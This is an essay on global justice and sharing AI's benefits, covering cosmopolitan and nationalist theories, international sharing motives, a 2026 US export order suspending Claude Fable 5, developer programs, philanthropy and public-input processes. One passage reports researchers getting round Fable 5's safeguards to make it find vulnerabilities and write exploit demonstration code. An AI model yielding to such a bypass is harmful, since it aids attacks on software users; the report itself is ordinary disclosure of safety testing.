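Rawls applied his difference principle, which puts the worst-off first, only within a single country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) recounts how this troubled many of his readers. Rawls thought that accidents of birth could not justify large inequalities, and a person's nationality is as much an accident as her parents' class. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge therefore argued for applying the principle to the whole world, a view often called cosmopolitan. Their argument goes like this:

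1. The difference principle applies wherever shared institutions divide up the advantages of cooperation.
2. The rules of international trade divide up such advantages among people in different countries.
3. So the principle applies to everyone in the world, and the global economy should do as much as possible for the world's worst-off people.

The British philosopher Brian Barry doubted that trade makes people partners in the relevant sense. People have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, and he did not think the spice trade had turned East and West into a single cooperative enterprise.

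The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), disputes that cooperation creates these duties. A state forces people to obey its laws and claims to act in their name, so Nagel thinks it owes each of them a justification for laws that leave some much poorer than others. In his view, it has no such relationship with foreigners and may bargain with them in its own citizens' interests, within limits. He still accepts a duty of "minimal concern" for people facing starvation or early death from easily preventable disease.

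Several philosophers take positions in between. David Miller thinks that shared nationality creates special duties, but that people everywhere also have a claim to a minimum. Rawls himself held that richer societies must help those too poor to maintain decent institutions, but only until they can manage on their own. Michael Walzer, in *Global and Local Justice*, would begin with concern for other people's suffering and a few widely shared moral principles, and leave anything more ambitious until later.

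The table shows what the main positions imply for an American fund, an American developer and the people who lost their jobs in Manila.

| Position | An American public fund | An American developer | The Manila workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan (Beitz, Pogge) | Should count foreigners equally | Should support rules that favour the world's poorest | Have a claim, but a weaker one than poorer people elsewhere |
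| Rawls's later view | May pay only Americans, if the country also helps societies that lack decent institutions | Has no separate duty to narrow global inequality | Have a claim mainly on their own government |
| Miller | May favour Americans once people abroad have a minimum | Should help with the minimum if governments fail to | Have a claim if they fall below the minimum |
| Nagel | May pay only Americans, beyond humanitarian aid | Must keep its contracts and promises | Have a claim only in severe need |

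At the IPO price, Anthropic's Fund could pay every American about $205, everyone alive about $8, or each person in extreme poverty $88, which is about a month's income or more for them. A cosmopolitan would find it hard to defend paying only Americans.

Nagel's view would excuse the US government for keeping the proceeds of a tax at home. It is much less useful to a company that has promised to benefit humanity, because a promise to foreigners is as binding as one to fellow citizens.

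### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine several arguments so that their conclusion doesn't depend on any one theory of justice. Their human rights argument starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, in which governments recognised a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People who need a technology to stay healthy or get an education therefore have a claim to it. Governments have the main duty to meet that claim, but if they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is best able to help, including a company. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met.

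Their argument from beneficence has no such limit. If someone can do enormous good while giving up little, she ought to do it. One might object that frontier AI costs billions of dollars to build. They reply that the cost should be judged relative to the possible gain, and that even billions are small by that measure, though they recognise that some philosophers count the absolute cost. The reply is stronger for sharing a finished model, which costs fairly little per extra user, than for giving away the profits that pay for the next one.

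They also argue that it is unfair for people's lives to depend so much on where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. This argument applies whatever caused the inequality, so nobody has to show that AI companies made it worse. The remaining two arguments depend on causes. One extends the idea of a common inheritance of knowledge to people who contribute to AI today, such as the miners who extract the minerals used in its chips. The other is that people who benefit from unfair global trade rules share a responsibility to put things right.

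Together these make a good case against letting a few people keep all the benefits, the position Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say how much each person should get, and they accept that those who build a technology may deserve more than others. They also allow that a developer can sometimes meet its responsibilities through ordinary sales, if prices don't keep too many people out. A company could use this to claim that its normal business is just. But they insist that people must be in a position to enjoy a benefit, and about two billion people have no internet access. A free chatbot gives those people nothing directly, though a clinic that used one might help them.

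### Why countries and companies share

Moral duty is only one reason to share AI internationally. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives of governments, companies and international organisations into three groups: inclusive growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. Each motive makes some kinds of sharing more attractive than others.

Someone who wants inclusive growth would probably favour sharing money and useful applications over computing power, because money can go straight to poor people, while computing power goes first to the few who know how to use it. Donors may also need to pay for basic infrastructure before AI can help. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study in the region found 47% online in cities and 12% in the countryside.

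Technological self-determination is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. This goal favours sharing resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training. But researchers may leave the country that trained them. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Computing power is also more secure when a country owns the chips than when it relies on cloud computing credits, which a donor can withdraw at any time.

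A government that shares AI for geopolitical reasons has reason to prefer giving access to finished systems, because it can attach conditions and withdraw the access. In 2024 the US government pledged $100 million to expand AI capacity and access in developing countries, and China has made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its AI initiative. Both want support for their views on how to govern AI and customers for their companies. Dennis and colleagues add that a country might agree to safety standards in return for a share of the benefits. It might also give up racing to build dangerous systems if it expected a share anyway. But giving a country advanced technology could make it more likely to race, because it would have a better chance of winning.

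*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues for sharing by the United States in particular. The US could, for example, offer allies monitored access to unreleased models if they helped to stop the spread of AI weapons. The post distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which means giving another country something that changes the balance of power between the two. China would probably not stop its own most advanced AI work in return for aid or cheap access, since the US could later cut off both. A country with far better AI might be able to break its promises with almost no consequences, as might a developer that has already earned enormous profits.

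### Money, technology and limits

The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere in December 2025, combines three policies that governments often discuss separately. Redistribution would move some of the economic gains to countries that are missing out. Technology transfer and capacity-building would help those countries use and develop AI themselves. Limits on dangerous capabilities would stop this sharing from spreading tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example. The framework also sets out what countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America need before they can use AI.

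Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. With money alone, a country would have to keep buying AI from abroad, and technology transfer alone may take decades to help poor people. Without limits, countries with the technology are unlikely to share much of it. The limits are the hardest part to make fair because the developers' home countries would probably decide what counts as dangerous, and they have a commercial interest in that decision.

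The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, shows how such a bargain can disappoint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but the countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the others kept theirs.

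*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, and cites the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement as a precedent. TRIPS requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. But each government chooses its own incentives and the agreement sets no minimum amount, so a similar agreement for AI would need firmer terms.

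### Depending on the giver

Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing can reinforce the power of the countries that do it. The United States and China compete to supply AI much as they compete to provide foreign aid, and a country that accepts help from one may find it harder to deal with the other. Wiaterek and Snoeij also object to the word "benefits" because it hides how much of the profit comes from resources taken from the countries that later receive help.

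The danger grows as a country comes to rely on what it receives. Suppose a health ministry stops training specialists because an American model reads its X-rays for free. If the developer starts to charge, or the American government wants a vote at the United Nations in return, the ministry is worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Dennis and colleagues list both risks, that a provider will break its promise and that it will use the promise as a threat. An agreement's conditions can also cause dependence, for example by forbidding a country to develop a competing model or requiring it to use the provider's cloud service.

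It would be unwise to refuse all help because of these risks. People would miss out on better medical care, and most countries already depend on foreigners for drugs, aircraft and software. Countries are safer with several suppliers, a copy of the system that they can run themselves, or something valuable that they could withhold in return.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the bird flu virus to the World Health Organization. Drug companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians probably could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a new system, under which vaccine makers contribute money every year and reserve some of their pandemic vaccines for the WHO to distribute. The agreement came from bargaining over samples that the companies needed. Withholding them was risky, because scientists also use them to watch for a pandemic.

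Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its market in a similar way. India has more potential customers than any other country open to American AI companies, so it could demand access to the best models and help building its own. Most poor countries don't have a market that large and would need to bargain together.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably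 check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but if its account is accurate, the order did little for security, because anyone it cut off could do the same with a Chinese model.

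Americans got access back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), all of them US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Some foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models and a large amount of computing power for joint testing. It announced no such arrangement with the other countries whose citizens had lost access.

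American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell who was American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality. If companies build such checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, including those who live in the United States. The government would lose much less support at home over such an order, so it might last longer than nineteen days.

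The episode is awkward for Nagel's view, which gives people the least protection from the rules they have the least influence over. The US government enforced a rule against billions of people without consulting them. On Nagel's reasoning, it did not owe them the kind of justification it owes citizens, because it did not claim to act in their name. Nagel made the same argument about immigration law.

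A government can still have good reasons to restrict a model. Hackers can misuse a model to attack hospitals in any country, so a restriction that worked would also benefit foreigners. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The provider can also limit access without ending it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to do so, such as offering a slightly older model, a narrow one built for medicine, or a closely monitored service. In June, foreigners kept something like the first option, because the order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

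Countries could also decide in advance who holds the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI together, and considers two ways for members to use it. They could all connect to one central service, which would be easier to secure but also easier for the host country to switch off. Or each member could have a licensed company run its own copy, which would be harder to cut off but would give spies more places to steal the model from. The paper also notes that careless or malicious use of AI in countries outside the group could harm rich countries, which gives them a selfish reason to share benefits in return for safety.

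### What developers have offered abroad

The most widespread offer is access to the products. By January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though all three excluded China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. Some of these exclusions follow from American sanctions or Chinese law, so the companies could not end all of them on their own.

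OpenAI has also lowered its price in some poorer countries. It introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, compared with the $8 it later charged in the United States. That November it began offering Indians a free year. At about the same time, Google was offering 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network. Indians gained from both offers, but the timing suggests the companies were competing for customers.

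Country programmes tend to mix help with investment:

- In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya, which included a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers.
- Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It asked partner countries to invest in its own worldwide data centre project in return.
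- In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda on health and education, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers. At the American price of $20 a month, a year of those licences would cost about $480,000.

The Rwandan licences are small, but they pass the additionality test more easily than a data centre that earns its owner a profit, because Anthropic is unlikely to make much money from them soon. Kenya may gain more from the larger project, through jobs, taxes and local computing power. A government should judge such a project as it would any other foreign investment, by asking what it gives up in tax breaks, electricity and water.

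Developers made few promises to share money at the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Several of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, joined Indian companies in voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in more languages. Better testing could help speakers of neglected languages, but a company could fulfil both commitments without giving anyone a cheaper service. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in poorer countries by 2030, and it expects to earn a return on much of that. Governments endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI.

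António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked at the summit for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build basic AI skills, data and computing power. He noted that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. Anthropic's Fund could cover the full $3 billion in one year by paying out 5% of its value.

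## Can a share of the money make up for having no say?

Suppose that a company shares the gains of AI by paying every adult in the world $60,000 a year for life. The money comes from a trust that the company can't touch, so nobody has to worry about losing it. In return, nobody outside the company helps to build AI or has a say in which systems get built, what they will and won't do, or who may use them.

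The translator would receive more than thirteen times the $4,500 she lost, but she could buy only what the company was willing to sell. The company might withhold its best medical model from a country whose government had criticised it, or refuse to serve a newspaper. It could change what its tutoring system taught children about history, and parents who objected would have no other system to use.

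### More than who gets what

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that philosophers were too quick to treat justice as a matter of who gets what. One of her examples is an Ohio city where a major employer announces it will close its plant. The residents laugh at talk of compensation. They need the money, but they mainly object that a private company can wreck the local economy without consulting them.

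Young calls this domination, which exists when institutions keep people from helping to decide what they do or the conditions they do it in. A well-paid person can still be dominated. Young also thought it was a mistake to treat power as a good to distribute like income, because power is a relationship between people.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached a similar view in her essay "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), which criticises the theory that justice means compensating people for bad luck. She imagined a state board sending cheques to disabled and untalented citizens, with letters regretting that their lives were worth less than other people's. The letters would be insulting however large the cheques were, and so would a letter telling the translator that nobody needs her any more, with $60,000 enclosed. Anderson wanted people to live as equals who have to justify their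 conduct to each other. She accepted unequal incomes, provided everyone had enough to take part in society as an equal.

The imaginary company easily provides enough income, but it doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. That doesn't mean the public should vote on every product. Carmakers also decide what to build, and few drivers mind, because they can buy another make and the law limits what carmakers may do. Young's and Anderson's objection is strong against a company with no rivals and no regulator. It is weaker against OpenAI or Anthropic today, but would become stronger if the industry shrank to one or two companies.

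### Preferring good results to meetings

Many people would take the $60,000, and they wouldn't obviously be wrong. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans didn't want to be more involved in politics and wanted competent people with no selfish motives to make the decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its 2025 work, reports that 58% of participants in its global surveys agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Some of them may have agreed because they had a low opinion of their representatives, more than because they trusted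 AI.

In 2009, Facebook promised to follow the result of user votes on changes to its policies if at least 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing these votes, and 88% of them were against. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if 300 million had voted, which is more people than have ever voted in a national election anywhere except India. Facebook then abolished the votes. Few people bother to vote when they know it won't count, so the low turnout is only weak evidence that most users didn't care.

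People may also give up their say for too little money. Suppose a voter thinks public control of AI is worth $10,000 a year to her, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the public keeps it. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so if she thinks only of herself, she gains by selling it for a dollar. If all voters value public control as she does and sell their votes, each gains a dollar and loses $10,000 a year.

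The preference for results is a good reason to let experts run things, but people should keep the power to replace them. Even people who care only about results need some way to respond when the results get worse.

### When nobody needs your work

The trust in the thought experiment hides a practical problem, because in reality somebody has to keep paying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse, argue that people could lose the means to insist on it. Their arguments have much in common:

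1. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI could eventually do most of this work, and governments could live on taxes from AI companies.
3. People could then no longer put pressure on governments and companies by withholding their work or taxes.
4. Votes, courts and protests may not be enough by themselves to protect people who depend on payments.
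5. So the payments might last only as long as those in control wanted to make them.

For example, a government might spend $30 billion a year on benefits in a country where a general strike would cost it $60 billion. Paying the benefits is cheaper than facing the strike. If AI does nearly all the work, so that a strike would cost only $5 billion, the threat of a strike can protect at most $5 billion of the benefits.

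Workers now receive about 60% of American national income. Kulveit and colleagues think dependence on workers does more to keep governments and markets responsive than people realise, and that people underestimate it because nobody has ever seen it disappear. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders in a way that automated forces might not. In one simplified model they illustrate, wages rise as AI improves, then collapse before it can do every task. If that is right, rising wages would reassure people while they still had the most power.

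A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would not solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens, who would lose the leverage they have as taxpayers. Someone whose whole income came from a public wealth fund might hesitate to join a protest against the government that ran it.

### What happened in countries with oil

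Both works compare a future economy run by AI with rentier states, which get most of their money from selling a resource rather than taxing their people. These states provide a rough test of the argument, since some shared the money and others didn't.

| Country | Power that people had | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | A stable democracy before it found oil | Good public services and a fund worth over $300,000 per person |
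| Oman | Few political rights, but a recent rebellion | New schools and clinics; child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Almost none | Very little; infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same years |
| Iran | Elections, under clerical control | A monthly cash payment from 2010 that lost most of its value to inflation |
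| Kuwait | An elected parliament, which the emir suspended in 2024 | Subsidies and government jobs, which continued after the suspension |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and both had long-serving autocrats. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that the two rulers treated their people differently because they faced different threats. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and had good reason to win people over. Threats of revolt have protected people elsewhere in the Gulf too. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and defend itself with cheap drones. They also note that a ruler who has shared money to keep the peace can always go back to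 repression.

Norway's example is less reassuring than it looks. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, so the state still depends on its people's work. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy its success, because Norway already had honest officials and a critical press. Even democratic Alaska pays a dividend well below what its old formula would have produced.

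Kuwait is closer to the thought experiment, since foreigners do most of the private-sector work and citizens live largely on oil money. Kuwaitis lost their parliament but kept their benefits, so a government can go on paying people who have neither economic nor political power. But Kuwait has also stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship since 2024, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government said many of these women could keep their benefits, but they now depend on that assurance.

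The premise about work is too strong if it means that people can protect themselves only by working. Retired people do little paid work, yet American Social Security pays out about $1.6 trillion a year, mostly to them, and politicians are afraid to cut it because retirees vote. Retirees also have working children who would object to cuts. No country has yet tested whether votes alone are enough to protect people when hardly anybody works.

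Critics can dispute the comparison. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Five countries that differ in religion, neighbours and history can't settle the question either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios of this kind, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If many people lost their jobs, they might well vote to interrupt it, but they would have to do so while governments still needed their work and their votes.

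A say is valuable even to someone who wants only the money, because it helps her make sure she gets it. Owning shares outright also helps, but the owner still depends on courts to protect her property and on a government that respects the courts.

### Who may choose the recipients?

Anthropic controls the fund that holds its 5% pledge, and its founders will choose where their own donations go. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and should be open to criticism like any other. Rich donors decide what counts as a public good and impose their choice on people who can't vote them out. Taxpayers also help pay for large donations. An Anthropic founder who sold shares would owe federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain, but nothing on shares given to charity. On the $113 billion that the founders have pledged,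 the tax avoided could reach about $27 billion.

Reich writes that Americans were once much more suspicious. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress for a charter for his foundation, his advisers offered to cap its size and to let a group of officials, including the US president and the chief justice, veto its trustees. Congress still didn't approve the charter, and Rockefeller got one from New York State in 1913. His advisers had offered far more outside control than Anthropic has announced for its Fund.

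The economist Milton Friedman made a similar complaint from the political right in 1970. He wrote that an executive who spends stockholders' money on good causes is in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, without having been elected. Anthropic has a fair answer to the complaint about the tax, since its stockholders apparently approved the first 5%, and everyone who bought shares in the IPO could read about the Fund beforehand. But stockholder approval doesn't give the public any part in choosing who benefits.

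Defenders of philanthropy reply that the alternative to a gift may be no gift at all. Beth Breeze, who studies giving at the University of Kent, argues in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021) that constant attacks on donors may make them give less. Elected governments also neglect people who can't vote for them. American politicians designed nearly all of their 2026 AI funds for Americans, whereas a private fund can pay for a clinic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Reich himself defends foundations because they support causes that a majority wouldn't and can try risky, decades-long experiments that companies and politicians tend to avoid.

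His second defence works better for research on AI safety or new medicines than for replacing lost wages, where the need is known and urgent. It is also weaker if the money is a debt rather than a gift, because a debtor can't choose whom to pay.

Donors can also let other people decide where their money goes. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 people decide how to distribute €25 million of her inheritance. Her organisers invited 10,000 residents of Austria at random and selected a group that reflected the population. The members met over several weekends, heard from experts, and divided the money among 77 organisations. Engelhorn had no veto, so the members had real power over the money, but nobody had elected them and the rest of the public could not overrule them.

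### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have asked the public for advice mainly on how their chatbots should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, to help write an alternative.

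Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They then sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with each statement, and multiplied the two chances to get the statement's score.

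A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One that 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller agreed with would score 0.38, even though about three-quarters of participants supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than the alternatives but still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority but not one too small to form its own group, and most participants agreed about most things anyway.

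About half of the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

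Using the public's constitution therefore barely reduced performance, but Anthropic did not adopt it. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with Anthropic's next generation of models in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the experiment, asking Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains how Claude should behave (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, and has published it partly so that people can give useful feedback.

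### OpenAI and Meta

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. It later formed a team to continue the work. It also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

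OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

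OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its own staff decided which to accept. According to LLMBase, a site that covers AI, the company clarified its wording on political content, refused to let users create political messages tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. It had good reason for some caution, since a person judging one answer can't easily see the danger of a million tailored political messages. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

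Meta has done the most to get people to talk to each other. In its community forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read balanced material, discuss it in groups of 8 to 10 and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after so the organisers can see whether discussion changed their minds. The forum on generative AI in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and one in October 2024 had 887 from five other countries.

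Meta gives one example of a forum leading to a product change. After a forum on bullying, it added a tool called "mute assist" to its virtual worlds. A company representative told Democracy Technologies that Meta's commitment was "very real" while it worked out how best to use public input. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. The forum included 503 people from India and the United States.

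| Process | Participants | Who decided what to adopt | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Anthropic | One principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2025 | 257 in the 2022 climate pilot, 503 to 1,545 in the forums on AI | Meta and its partners | Mute assist |
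| Engelhorn's council, 2024 | 50 in Austria | The participants | €25 million to 77 organisations |

### What a say would cover

The companies asked people how chatbots should behave and how agents should be used, but not whether to release a dangerous model, how much of the profit to share or who should receive it. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that under OpenAI's safety rules, staff assess a model's risks and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that clearly requires managers to leave release decisions to the board. He called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

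The public can influence these decisions through legislation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, Stanford's lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Their conclusions weren't binding either, but the lawmakers who could use them are accountable to voters. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, as Engelhorn's were. An assembly could reasonably decide how to weigh safety research against payments to people who have lost work, because that is a question of priorities, but it would be a poor judge of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

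Anthropic could try this and give the public a say over part of the money, while keeping control of what it builds. At the IPO price, if the Fund paid out 5% of its value a year and a randomly chosen panel directed a tenth of that, the panel would have about $350 million a year to distribute. Translators would have the same chance as anyone else of sitting on the panel, and those not chosen could argue their case to it.
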